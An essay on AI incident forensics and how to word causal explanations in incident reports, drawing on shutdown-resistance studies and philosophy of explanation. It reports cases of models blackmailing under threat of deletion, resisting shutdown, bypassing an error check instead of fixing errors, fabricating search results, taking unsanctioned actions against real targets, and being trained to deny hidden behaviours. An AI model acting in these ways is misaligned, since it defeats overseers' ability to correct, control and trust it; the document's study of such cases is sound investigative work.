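Suppose an agent deletes the code that monitors it. If it was trying to make the program faster, blocking destructive actions until a person approves them might be enough. If it was evading oversight, it would probably look for a way around the block. Investigators call the work of telling these cases apart model forensics. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* counts an action as misaligned if the model knew that it went against the user's intent and did it anyway, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising. The duty to report under California's SB 53 can also depend on this distinction.

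The post lists ten cases in which researchers found a less alarming explanation for alarming behaviour. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers inserted fake defamatory content about Anthropic into the real ones. Researchers found that the model had taken the content for an attack, and its training had taught it to ignore such attacks. In another test, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people when faced with deletion. The rate fell from 86% to 18% when researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

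These cases show that investigators should look for innocent explanations. The researchers chose them to make that point, so they are not evidence of how often investigators will find one. The explanation is also less innocent in one case than in the others. Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions to complete tasks, and Anthropic attributed this to an overzealous drive to achieve the user's goals. A regulator might reasonably regard such a drive as the problem.

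### The shutdown study

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Many readers could take this for a survival instinct. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested that explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind's own model, in a similar setting in the company's paper *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*.

The model had to request maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the machine down, which would prevent the model from submitting its answers. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately, so trying to save its work or submit early counted as non-compliance. A low compliance score therefore does not mean that the model usually sabotaged anything.

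In non-compliant runs, what Gemini wrote after the warning showed it looking for a way to finish the task or save its progress. The researchers suspected that the instructions did not make clear which one mattered more. To test this, they changed the instructions and then the timing of the shutdown, running each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
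| Nothing about shutdown before the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

If Gemini had been trying to survive, the threat to wipe it should have made it resist more. The last version was a control that kept the original wording but removed the conflict between the two tasks. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, both with the clearer instructions and in the control, over 500 runs each. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance in this setting. It did not rule out self-preservation, but considered the setting too confusing to provide good evidence of it.

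The clearer instructions gave shutdown priority, but they also told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether in an attempt to comply. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from the second change. The exact wording also matters. Palisade clarified its instructions too but did not eliminate the resistance, and Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also reports that the behaviour was sensitive to wording. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. A company that reports such a repair should therefore quote the new instruction exactly and say where it appeared.

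One reader objected in the comments that the model had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, and that a clear instruction had outweighed this reasoning. One of the researchers replied that following an instruction to finish a task was enough to explain the results, without any general drive to survive. The experiment can't settle this, since both views predict that the model will comply when the instruction is clear. A company with results like these could tell its board that the new instruction stopped the resistance in this setting, but could not promise that the model would allow shutdown in a setting where nobody had given the instruction.

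### Shortcuts and whistleblowing

Investigators often have to test several possible motives, and they may never find one decisive factor. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 paper on model forensics, studies six settings in which AI agents do something concerning. The researchers first read the chain of thought for possible explanations, then changed the prompt or the setting to test them. Because they couldn't know a model's true motive, they looked for agreement between separate experiments.

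In one setting, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had to add an automatic error check to some software and save its changes. The software already contained many errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how the researchers tested three explanations:

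- If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should take fewer shortcuts when there were fewer errors to fix. It did.
- If Kimi mistakenly believed that it should leave the errors alone, it should sometimes give this advice when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did.
- If Kimi knew that the developer would disapprove, it might hide what it had done by choosing a narrow review that would miss the shortcut. It did not choose the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut.

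The researchers concluded that Kimi had a real tendency to avoid effort, but they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They were more cautious about the second finding, because Kimi might have noticed the test, misunderstood the choice of review or been unwilling to hide its work for some other reason. A report could state the first finding fairly firmly. For the second, it should describe how the investigators looked for concealment and say that they found none.

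Aditya and Gerson investigated a case with more than one cause. They asked a related model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. Kimi raised concerns about this in the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers removed the ethical content, the rate fell to 35%, and it reached about 3% only when they removed several factors together. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once they had removed other factors. An investigator who tests each factor separately may therefore wrongly rule out one that contributed.

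### The model's own account of its reasons

Asking the model why it acted is quick, but the answer is weak evidence. As Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 showed, a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Kimi's stated reasons for speaking up in the investor email were also misleading. It cited many motives at once, and ethics was not the one it cited most often, even though the ethical content made the largest difference. A company that ranked the causes by how often Kimi cited them would have got the order wrong.

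*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the faithfulness of models' chain of thought by inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changed. The models sometimes relied heavily on the text and sometimes mostly ignored it. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models were less faithful.

Newer models may report their reasoning more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training, though the test used only one type of hint on one set of questions. It also cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, and that a chain of thought can appear faithful while omitting a key factor. So a good benchmark score can't establish that a model's chain of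 thought was faithful during an incident.

Hint tests also have a weakness. In a typical one, researchers tell the model that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The study used fairly small models, but the point applies to incident reports too. An investigator shouldn't treat the omission of a factor as proof that the model concealed it, or a mention as proof that the factor influenced the model.

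Evidence on direct questioning is mixed. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves matched their actual state both after researchers had made them harmful and after the researchers had reversed this. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. The models do not admit to these behaviours when asked, because the researchers trained them not to. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary models hide things, but it does show that a denial is weak evidence if the model's training could have taught it to deny.

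The chain of thought is still a good place to find explanations to test. Google DeepMind noticed the conflict between Gemini's two tasks by reading the model's reasoning, then confirmed that the conflict mattered by removing it.

### METR's questions and retraining

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, which METR published in July 2026. The first group of questions concerns the misbehaviour itself:

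- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, and did different copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The second group is about the root cause. METR wants to know whether investigators can trace the behaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned measures would reliably address the cause.

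METR wants incident investigators to be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data automatically, for example to count similar incidents during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first to establish basic facts. This two-step approach would fit rules that let a company report in stages.

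METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was narrow. According to its statement, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. They concentrated on one week in July, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, so they were poorly placed to answer METR's questions about how training had produced the behaviour.

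A company may be able to test a suspicion about its training data by repeating one stage of training, rather than retraining the model from scratch. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2, an openly released family of models, during a late stage of training in which the model learned from pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The researchers ranked the pairs by how strongly they suspected them, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated only this stage. They also repeated it with the original data to tell whether a change came from the altered data or from the retraining itself. The method requires a saved copy of the model from just before the suspect stage, so developers should include such copies in the records they preserve.

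### A scale of evidence

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in AI models need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. Incident reports have the same problem, and careful wording can at least show readers how strong the evidence is. The scale below uses the furniture shop's chatbot as its example, and the quoted sentences and figures are invented.

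| Evidence | What the investigator did | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the logs | Found the factor in the records, and nothing that rules it out | "The missing rule on sale items may have contributed." |
| Reproduced | Ran the same system under the same conditions and saw the failure again | "The chatbot made false promises in 60 of 200 test runs. We have not established why." |
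| Predicted | Confirmed a prediction that the rival explanations do not make | "The missing rule probably contributed." |
| Changed the factor and the rate fell | Altered one thing, kept the rest the same and compared the rates | "The missing rule contributed. When we added it, false promises fell from 60 to 20 in 200 runs." |
| Removed the factor and the behaviour stopped | Did the same, saw no further failures, and saw them return when the factor was restored | "In the conditions we tested, the missing rule caused the false promises. With the rule added, there were none in 1,000 runs." |

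A model's own explanation of a failure belongs in the first row until someone tests it. A developer's statement that certain training data probably caused the failure also belongs there if it is based only on the timing of a change.

Each claim in an investigation gets its own grade. The Kimi study showed by intervention that fewer errors led to fewer shortcuts. The claim that Kimi was avoiding effort is inferred from this and other results, so it belongs in the "predicted" row. The shutdown study's claim about instructions comes close to the last row, but its evidence against a general survival drive is weaker.

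A failure that seems to have stopped may still occur at a low rate. If a system doesn't fail in 1,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a chatbot that handles 100,000 similar conversations a month would make about 300 false promises a month. Before putting the system back into service, a board needs to know the number of runs as well as the result.

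An intervention can also remove too much. If the shop made its chatbot refuse every question about refunds, the false promises would stop, but the shop would not learn whether the missing rule had caused them. The investigator should check that the chatbot still answers other refund questions correctly. For a claim about training data, the last two rows generally require retraining. A company that cannot retrain the model can still show that a prompt or a tool caused a failure, but it should write "may have" or "probably" when it attributes a failure to the training data.

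## Choosing the level of explanation

An investigation can produce several true, well-supported explanations of a failure that would lead a board to order different repairs. Philosophers have long argued about which of several true explanations is best, and especially about why a less detailed one sometimes seems better. Report writers can use tests drawn from these arguments, although each test has known weaknesses. An invented case about a benefits agency illustrates how the tests can help.

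### The benefits agency

The agency uses a model to pick claims for fraud review, and the model normally flags 4% of them. Then the agency updates its intake software, and over the next month 5,500 of 40,000 claims reach the model with no date. All 5,000 paper claims lose their date, and so do 500 of the 35,000 online claims. The model flags 30% of the claims with no date and still flags 4% of the others.

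| Claims | Number | Flags expected at 4% | Actual flags | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, no date | 5,000 | 200 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Online, no date | 500 | 20 | 150 | 130 |
| Online, with a date | 34,500 | 1,380 | 1,380 | 0 |
| All | 40,000 | 1,600 | 3,030 | 1,430 |

The agency could report the cause in at least three ways:

- "The model over-flags paper claims."
- "The model over-flags claims with no date."
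- "A blank date adds 2.33 to the log-odds of a flag."

All three statements are true. Anyone who compared the two groups would notice the paper claims first, because the model flagged 30% of them and 4.4% of online claims. The second statement covers all 1,430 excess flags, but a board that acted on the first would recheck the flagged paper claims and miss the 130 excess flags on people who had applied online.

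The third statement is based on the odds of a flag, which are the probability of a flag divided by the probability of no flag. A rate of 4% means odds of 1 to 24, and a rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, which are about 10.3 times as high. The natural logarithm of 10.3 is 2.33. An auditor can use this number to check what the agency says. If the model normally flags 10% of a batch of test claims, blanking their dates should raise the rate to about 53%. The board would restore the dates and recheck the same claims with or without this number.

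The first two statements are at the pattern level and the third is a simple mechanistic account. So the writer has to choose between a broader and a narrower pattern, and between the pattern and the mechanism. These two choices need different tests.

### Fixing the contrast

"Why did the model flag so many claims?" can mean several things. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that a why-question is about why one thing happened rather than certain alternatives. People seldom state the alternatives. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he chose it over the other fruit in the garden, or why he didn't hand it back to Eve, and "because he was hungry" answers only the second question well.

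The agency's readers could have at least four contrasts in mind:

- Why did the model flag 3,030 claims rather than 1,600? Because 5,500 claims reached it with no date.
- Why did those claims lose their dates rather than keep them? The answer lies in the software update.
- Why did the extra flags reach the fraud reviewers rather than set off an alarm? Perhaps because nobody was monitoring the flag rate.
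- Why did the model flag this claimant rather than her neighbour, whose claim had no date either? The missing date can't answer this.

The last question resembles van Fraassen's example of a mayor with paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. The syphilis explains why he fell ill and his brothers didn't, but not why he fell ill and the other members of his country club didn't, if they all have untreated syphilis too. At the agency, the model left 70% of the undated claims alone, so a missing date doesn't explain why it acted on one undated claim and not another. The sentence that serves the board well would therefore be a poor reply to a claimant who appeals.

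A reader's interests also affect which causes are worth mentioning. Van Fraassen borrows an example of a fatal road accident from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner, for example, takes the brakes as given and asks what a clearer view would have changed.

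The same thing could easily happen at the agency. The software team takes the model as given and says the claims should have had dates, while the model's developers take the data as given and say a blank date should not look suspicious. Each team is right about its own repair. A writer who mentions only one of these causes in effect chooses the repair for the board, so the writer should give both and say what each repair would achieve.

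Peter Lipton, who also worked on contrastive explanation, proposed explaining why one thing happened rather than another by finding a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the history of the second. The agency would compare this month with last month and list what changed. The list would include the missing dates, but also everything else in the update and any change in who was claiming.

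So contrast narrows the list of candidates but cannot by itself identify the cause. Van Fraassen discusses an earlier proposal on which a good answer makes the event more probable than its alternatives. By that standard, a falling barometer would explain a storm. The claims filed on paper could be a similar case, since being on paper predicts a flag very well but the records do not yet show that it contributes to one. Van Fraassen also insists that context can select only among scientifically relevant factors. A board's long-standing worry about its paper forms may explain why it asks about them, but it is not evidence that the forms are to blame.

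### Two reruns

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) summarises how the philosopher James Woodward defines causation. One factor causes another if, in some background circumstances, an intervention on the first would change the second. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it can change the effect only through the factor in question.

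The agency should therefore keep the new software and run two smaller tests rather than reverse the whole update. Reversing it would restore the dates and probably reduce the flags, but it would also undo every other change in the update, so the agency couldn't tell whether the missing dates were the cause. In the first test, the agency restores the dates on the paper claims and runs the model again. In the second, it removes the dates from 5,000 online claims that still have them and runs the model on those.

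| Rerun | Flags before | Flags after, if paper is what matters | Flags after, if the blank date is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the dates on the 5,000 paper claims | 1,500 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Remove the dates from 5,000 other online claims | 200 | 200 | 1,500 |

Suppose both results match the last column. The first rerun shows that the paper claims would not have had the extra flags if they had kept their dates. By itself, it doesn't rule out that a blank date could cause the extra flags only in combination with something else about those claims, such as an old version of the form. The second rerun makes this unlikely, because ordinary online claims also get the extra flags when their dates are removed.

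The agency has to blank the dates in the same way as the update did, because an empty field, a zero and a placeholder such as 1 January 1900 may affect the model very differently, even if they look much the same to a clerk. It should also restore the dates on the 500 undated online claims, where flags should fall from 150 to 20. Together with the results for the paper claims, this rerun would identify the people whose flags were due to the fault. Of the 1,650 undated claims that the model flagged, 220 would still be flagged with their dates restored.

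But both the missing date and the paper form meet Woodward's basic definition, which requires only that some intervention would make a difference in some circumstances. If the paper claimants had applied online, there would have been fewer flags, because most of their claims would have kept their dates. Only 500 of 35,000 online claims lost them.

The reruns provide a better reason to prefer the date. The model flags 4% of dated claims and 30% of undated ones, whether they arrived on paper or online, so how a claim arrived makes no further difference once it is known whether the claim has a date. Woodward has more recently called this conditional irrelevance, and a writer can check for it with a small table of rates. The date still makes a large difference among online claims, so the reverse does not hold. The report can therefore leave out the paper form when it states what the model responds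 to, but it should mention the form when it explains how so many claims lost their dates.

### Neither too broad nor too narrow

Stephen Yablo introduced the idea of proportionality in 1992 with the example of Sophie, a pigeon who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks it is at least better to say that the target's red colour caused the peck than that its scarlet colour did. "Scarlet" is too specific because it leaves out the fact that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red.

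Yablo goes further, claiming that the statement about scarlet is false. This seems too strong for incident reports. An agency that wrote "The model over-flagged paper claims with no date" would have told the truth. The weaker claim is enough to show the sentence's flaw, which is that it gives readers no reason to think online claims were affected too.

Woodward turned the idea into a requirement that the stated cause convey accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and only that information. At the agency, one candidate cause is too narrow and another is too broad.

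| Stated cause | Claims it covers | Excess flags among them | Result of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper claims with no date | 5,000 | 1,300 | The agency misses 130 excess flags |
| Claims with no date | 5,500 | 1,430 | The agency finds them all |
| Claims received after the update | 40,000 | 1,430 | The agency also rechecks 1,380 flags that the fault did not cause |

The narrow statement would also lead to worse predictions. If 3,000 online claims lost their dates next month, there would be about 780 extra flags, but a reader who had heard only about paper claims would expect none.

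Describing a failure too narrowly is worse than describing it too broadly. A narrow description leaves some people without a remedy, and they may never find out why, whereas a broad one mostly creates extra work. In the first days after an incident, before anyone has run the tests, the agency would do better to err on the broad side and tell the regulator that any claim received since the update may be affected. It can narrow the statement in a later report.

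### The choice of comparison

Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality seems to favour red over scarlet only because people make unstated assumptions about the alternatives. Suppose the alternative to the scarlet target is a cyan one. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each colour goes with exactly one result. Red and not red match her behaviour just as well. If proportionality requires only that causes and effects match one to one, it gives no reason to choose red over scarlet.

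The objection describes a real danger for incident reports. The agency could write, "The model flagged 30% of undated paper claims and 4% of dated online claims." The sentence is true and the two rates match the two groups, but it leaves out the 500 undated online claims. An analyst who compares the group with the most problems to a group with none will naturally omit them without meaning to.

Franklin-Hall argues that an obvious repair, requiring the alternatives to cover every possibility, goes too far. Under this requirement, which Franklin-Hall calls exhaustivity, the best explanation of Sophie's pecking would have to list everything else that might also make her peck, such as being given food, having her chin tickled or having her brain stimulated with a current. Likewise, an ecologist explaining a shortage of rabbits could not cite only a rise in foxes, but would also have to include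 floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and an earthquake that might have collapsed the burrows, even though none of these happened.

In the agency's case, an exhaustive cause would be "The claims had no date, or shared a bank account with another claim, or had some other feature that raises the score." This would cover every flag the model could raise, but would not help the board decide anything.

A further requirement is stability, which is greater when the cause needs fewer background conditions to have its effect. This seems to favour shorter explanations, because a long list of causes depends on the background conditions for every item. Franklin-Hall replies that one can write those conditions into the description of the cause. The description then holds whatever happens, but it is even less useful than before. She concludes that these rules cannot identify the explanations scientists actually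 give unless something first limits which variables are allowed.

Franklin-Hall considers two possible limits. One is to allow only "natural" properties, in a sense metaphysicians would have to define. The other, from the philosopher John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. She doubts that Campbell's limit works for science, because the right explanation would then depend on the tools available at the time, and nobody can manipulate most of what astrophysicists study.

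The doubt matters much less for an incident report, which people read to find out what they can do. "No date" is a good description partly because the agency can find every such claim with one search and restore the dates. Still, a writer who thinks of control too narrowly can pick the wrong variable. A board that was already planning to close the paper channel might regard "paper" as the variable it controls and close the channel, but undated online claims would still attract extra flags. The writer should consider everything the agency could change, not only what is on the board's agenda.

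Philosophers still disagree about what makes one level of explanation better than another. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) argues against Franklin-Hall that the interventionist account does explain why people prefer moderately abstract explanations, which balance specificity and generality. According to Franklin-Hall's *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, the best explanations cite causes that are abstract and make the outcome stable. "The claims had no date" does well on either view.

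They disagree about what makes such explanations good, but a writer does not have to wait for them to agree. Because of Franklin-Hall's objection, the report should name the comparison group each time it gives a rate, and the investigators should divide the data in other ways, for example by office, language or type of benefit, before they settle on a description. If the 30% rate holds in every group, the description is probably broad enough. This check can't detect differences between groups that the agency's data don't distinguish. If the model treats undated claims from recent immigrants more harshly, and the agency holds no data on immigration, the table of rates will not show it.

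### Leaving out the mechanism

Proportionality helps a writer choose between "paper claims with no date" and "claims with no date", where one description is a more specific version of the other. It does not help in the same way with the choice between "no date" and the figure of 2.33. Franklin-Hall separates these two kinds of choice and illustrates the second with two explanations of a car's acceleration. One mentions only the pedal, and the other follows the parts of the engine between the pedal and the wheels. She points out that by Woodward's standards the engine explanation is always deeper, because it also covers what would happen if the link between pedal and speed broke down. A writer who wants to leave the mechanism out of a report therefore needs a separate argument for doing so.

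Hilary Putnam gave a famous example in the 1970s of how too much detail can spoil an explanation. A board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. One could try to explain this by calculating the paths of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be either a terrible explanation or none at all, because it would bury the facts that matter, which are that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg fits only one of the holes. Those facts also explain the result for pegs of wood or steel, whose particles are quite different.

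The argument works as long as the peg stays rigid. If the peg softened in the sun and someone pushed it through the round hole, an explanation would have to mention what it was made of. Similarly, "The model over-flags claims with no date" is enough while the agency's model stays as it is. If the agency retrains the model and wants to know whether the fault will return, someone will have to look at how the new version handles missing dates.

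Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit explain how a general description can be informative without mentioning what directly caused the event. In their example, water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck the glass and broke it, but if they had not, others would have, because the water's temperature ensured that some molecules would strike hard enough. They call an explanation that cites the temperature a program explanation, because the temperature is a little like a computer program that guarantees a result without itself moving any of the parts.

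Suppose the agency has three regional offices, each running a slightly different version of the model. A blank date might add 2.33 to the log-odds in one region, 2.1 in another and 2.6 in the third. A report that gave all three numbers would contain more information, but the board could easily miss that all three versions have the same fault. Describing the fault as "no date" makes this plain. If the third version ignored blank dates, however, the description would be false in that region, and the agency would spend money on a repair it did not need there. Somebody should therefore test the pattern on every version in service before the writer leaves out the mechanism.

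For neural networks, researchers also have a formal method, called causal abstraction, for testing whether a simple description matches the computation inside.

Michael Strevens offers a more systematic rule for removing detail. The explainer starts with a set of statements about causes that together entail the outcome, removes every statement that the outcome does not depend on, and makes the rest as general as possible while the outcome still follows. The remaining statements describe what made the difference to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* calls this the kairetic model and notes that, under it, all explanations of why or how something happened are causal, at least in an extended sense.

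The agency might begin with these statements:

- The update ran on the night of 2 June.
- It removed the dates from 5,000 paper claims and 500 online claims.
- The odds of a flag are normally 1 to 24, and a blank date adds 2.33 to the log-odds.
- The model treated the other 34,500 claims as usual.

The first statement isn't needed to derive the 1,430 extra flags. The second can become "It removed the dates from 5,500 claims." The third can become "The model flags 30% of undated claims instead of 4%", because 26% of 5,500 is still 1,430. The fourth has to stay because extra flags among the other claims would change the total.

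The more exactly the writer states the outcome, the more detail the report needs to explain it. If the board only wants to know why flags rose, the writer can cut the figures as well and keep one sentence about missing dates. If the board has to pay for staff to recheck the flags, it needs to know that there are 1,650 of them. A writer who finds it hard to decide what to cut may not have settled what the report should explain.

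The rule applies to statements in an explanation, so investigators can make mistakes if they apply it directly to a working system. In Aditya and Gerson's tests of the investor email, for example, one contributing factor seemed to make no difference when they changed it alone. Strevens avoids this mistake by starting from a single complete route to the outcome. A writer can do the same by asking whether the stated causes would be enough on their own to produce the failure.

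Strevens also limits how general an explanation can be by requiring it to describe one kind of causal process. Without this limit, "The claims had no date" could grow into a list of everything that raises a score. The requirement sounds right, but someone has to decide what counts as one kind, so Franklin-Hall's problem about variables partly returns.

### The case for more detail

Carl Craver and David Kaplan defend mechanistic explanation, which shows how the parts of a system and their activities produce what the system does. They resist the idea that leaving things out makes an explanation better, and argue that a model with more relevant details about a mechanism explains more than one with fewer, other things being equal. They count a detail as relevant only if it bears on why the system did one thing rather than another. For example, the 2.33 might count, but the colour of the agency's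 servers never would.

According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies believing that more detail is always better, as critics have sometimes claimed. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that people leave details out for legitimate practical reasons. This brings him closer to Strevens than it may first appear, and both would leave out irrelevant detail. They disagree about relevant detail about the mechanism. Strevens would remove it if the outcome followed without it, while Craver and Kaplan would count it as part of the full explanation even when a writer has good reason to omit it.

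Craver and Kaplan are right about the investigation file for an incident. Nobody knows in advance which questions an auditor or a court will ask, so a detail that seems irrelevant today may be needed later. If the agency later extends the model to a benefit where it normally flags 10% of claims, the agency can use the figure of 2.33 to predict how serious another loss of dates would be. If the file records only "30% instead of 4%", the agency will have to run the tests again.

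Their argument is weaker as advice on what to show a board. Van Fraassen illustrates this with an imaginary being who knows everything. It would always have the information needed to answer any request for an explanation, but that information becomes an explanation only when someone selects from it to answer a particular question. A company that hands over its complete logs has therefore not explained the incident, even though the logs may contain the information needed to explain it.

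The argument also needs a clearer standard of relevance. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have not yet supplied the principles they rely on to decide which causes to cite, how to divide a system into parts and how many levels down an explanation should go. This is a practical problem for large neural networks, because researchers still disagree about what the parts are. Two teams could each add detail that is relevant by their own standards, yet describe the same failure in terms that no reader could compare.

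The agency can keep both documents, giving the board a few sentences about missing dates and the auditor a technical annex with the 2.33 figure, the two reruns and the rates in each group. The shorter version may or may not give the directors a better understanding. Theories of understanding and experiments with readers address that question more directly than theories of explanation do.

### A procedure for choosing

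The tests fit together in four steps. Each one deals with a weakness in the step before it.

1. **Fix the contrast.** Write down what happened and what the reader expected to happen instead, with numbers where possible. For the agency's board this is "3,030 flags rather than 1,600". If the reader has two contrasts in mind, write two explanations.
2. **Find the difference-maker.** List what differs between the two cases, then change one factor at a time and rerun the system. Where two factors usually occur together, as paper and missing dates do, look for or create cases that have only one of them.
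3. **Drop what changes no answer.** Remove a detail if the reader would make the same decision and the same predictions without it. Keep the detail in the file. Then check that the shorter description has not become too narrow or too broad, by counting the cases it misses and the unaffected cases it includes.
4. **Go one level down if the remedy would differ.** Ask what could be producing the pattern. If every plausible answer leads to the same repair, stop. If not, investigate until only one repair remains.

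After three steps, the agency could write this for its board: "The model flagged 30% of claims with no date for fraud review, instead of the usual 4%. The June update removed the date from 5,500 claims, 500 of them made online, which led to 1,430 extra flags. When we restored the dates, the rate returned to 4%." The board can now order staff to restore the dates and recheck the flagged claims.

The fourth step matters if the board also wants to prevent a repeat, because some claims will always arrive without a date. The model may have learned from past cases that fraudulent claims often have blanks. Or the intake software may be turning each blank into 1 January 1970, a common default in computer systems, which makes the claim appear more than fifty years old. Either cause would produce the same results in the two reruns. If the model learned the pattern from past cases, the agency would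 have to retrain it or send undated claims to a person. If the software is converting the blanks, the agency would have to correct the conversion, and it should check every other date field that passes through the same software.

To find out which it is, the agency can check what the model receives when a date is missing. If the field arrives as 1970, the agency can send the model a few hundred ordinary claims with the date left empty rather than set to 1970. If the rate for these claims stays near 4%, the conversion is at fault and the board does not need to have the model changed.

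## Writing the pattern-level account and tracing it to design

The three sentences the benefits agency wrote for its board contain almost everything a pattern-level account needs: the condition under which the model fails, what it then does, how often this happens, and what stops it. They leave out that the model still treated dated claims normally. With that fact, staff would know which claims they could leave alone.

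### The five parts

The furniture shop's sentence about its chatbot is less complete. It gives the condition, the behaviour and one case where the failure does not occur, but no failure rate or remedy. The table fills these gaps with invented test results.

| Part | The furniture shop's version | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "A customer names a well-known brand and asks about a refund that our policy text does not cover." | Search the logs for the people affected |
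| Behaviour | "The chatbot promises the refund." | Judge the harm |
| Rate | "It did this in 60 of 200 test conversations." | Estimate how many customers it misled |
| Where it does not occur | "It made no false promises in 200 conversations about obscure brands." | Keep the rest of the service running |
| What would stop it | "Adding the missing rule cut the false promises to 20 in 200. Sending these questions to staff would stop the rest." | Choose a repair |

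If the shop had written only that the new rule "addresses the problem", the board might have restored a chatbot that still misled one in ten of these customers. The shop should also avoid the word "never" for obscure brands, because zero failures in 200 conversations is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

A rate can mislead readers who do not know what was counted. In summer 2026, two organisations published figures on AI agents that had acted against real people or organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six such runs among 141,006. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports ten among 122, a rate about 1,900 times as high. But Anthropic's total covers every run in which its model Claude might have reached the internet,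 and Anthropic does not say how many had the faulty connection that made the incidents possible. AISI gave its agents internet access in every run. Anthropic's figure therefore shows how rare the incidents were across its testing, while AISI's is closer to how often agents misbehave when they have the chance.

By AISI's count, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%), and none of the 44 runs with five other models. Comparing runs is fairer than comparing actions, since one agent can take many actions in a run. But some agents used material that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not fully independent and the percentages are less certain than they look.

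A percentage increase doesn't show how common a behavior is unless the report also gives the starting rate. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. That would be a striking change if one in ten replies had contained the word before, but almost nobody would notice if it had been one in a million.

### From the pattern to its source

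Where a failure is most common can indicate its cause. ChatGPT used to offer a personality setting called "Nerdy". According to Clauday's *OpenAI's goblin postmortem*, this setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. That means Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses. The cause was a reward signal, a score used in training, that favoured playful creature metaphors in Nerdy responses.

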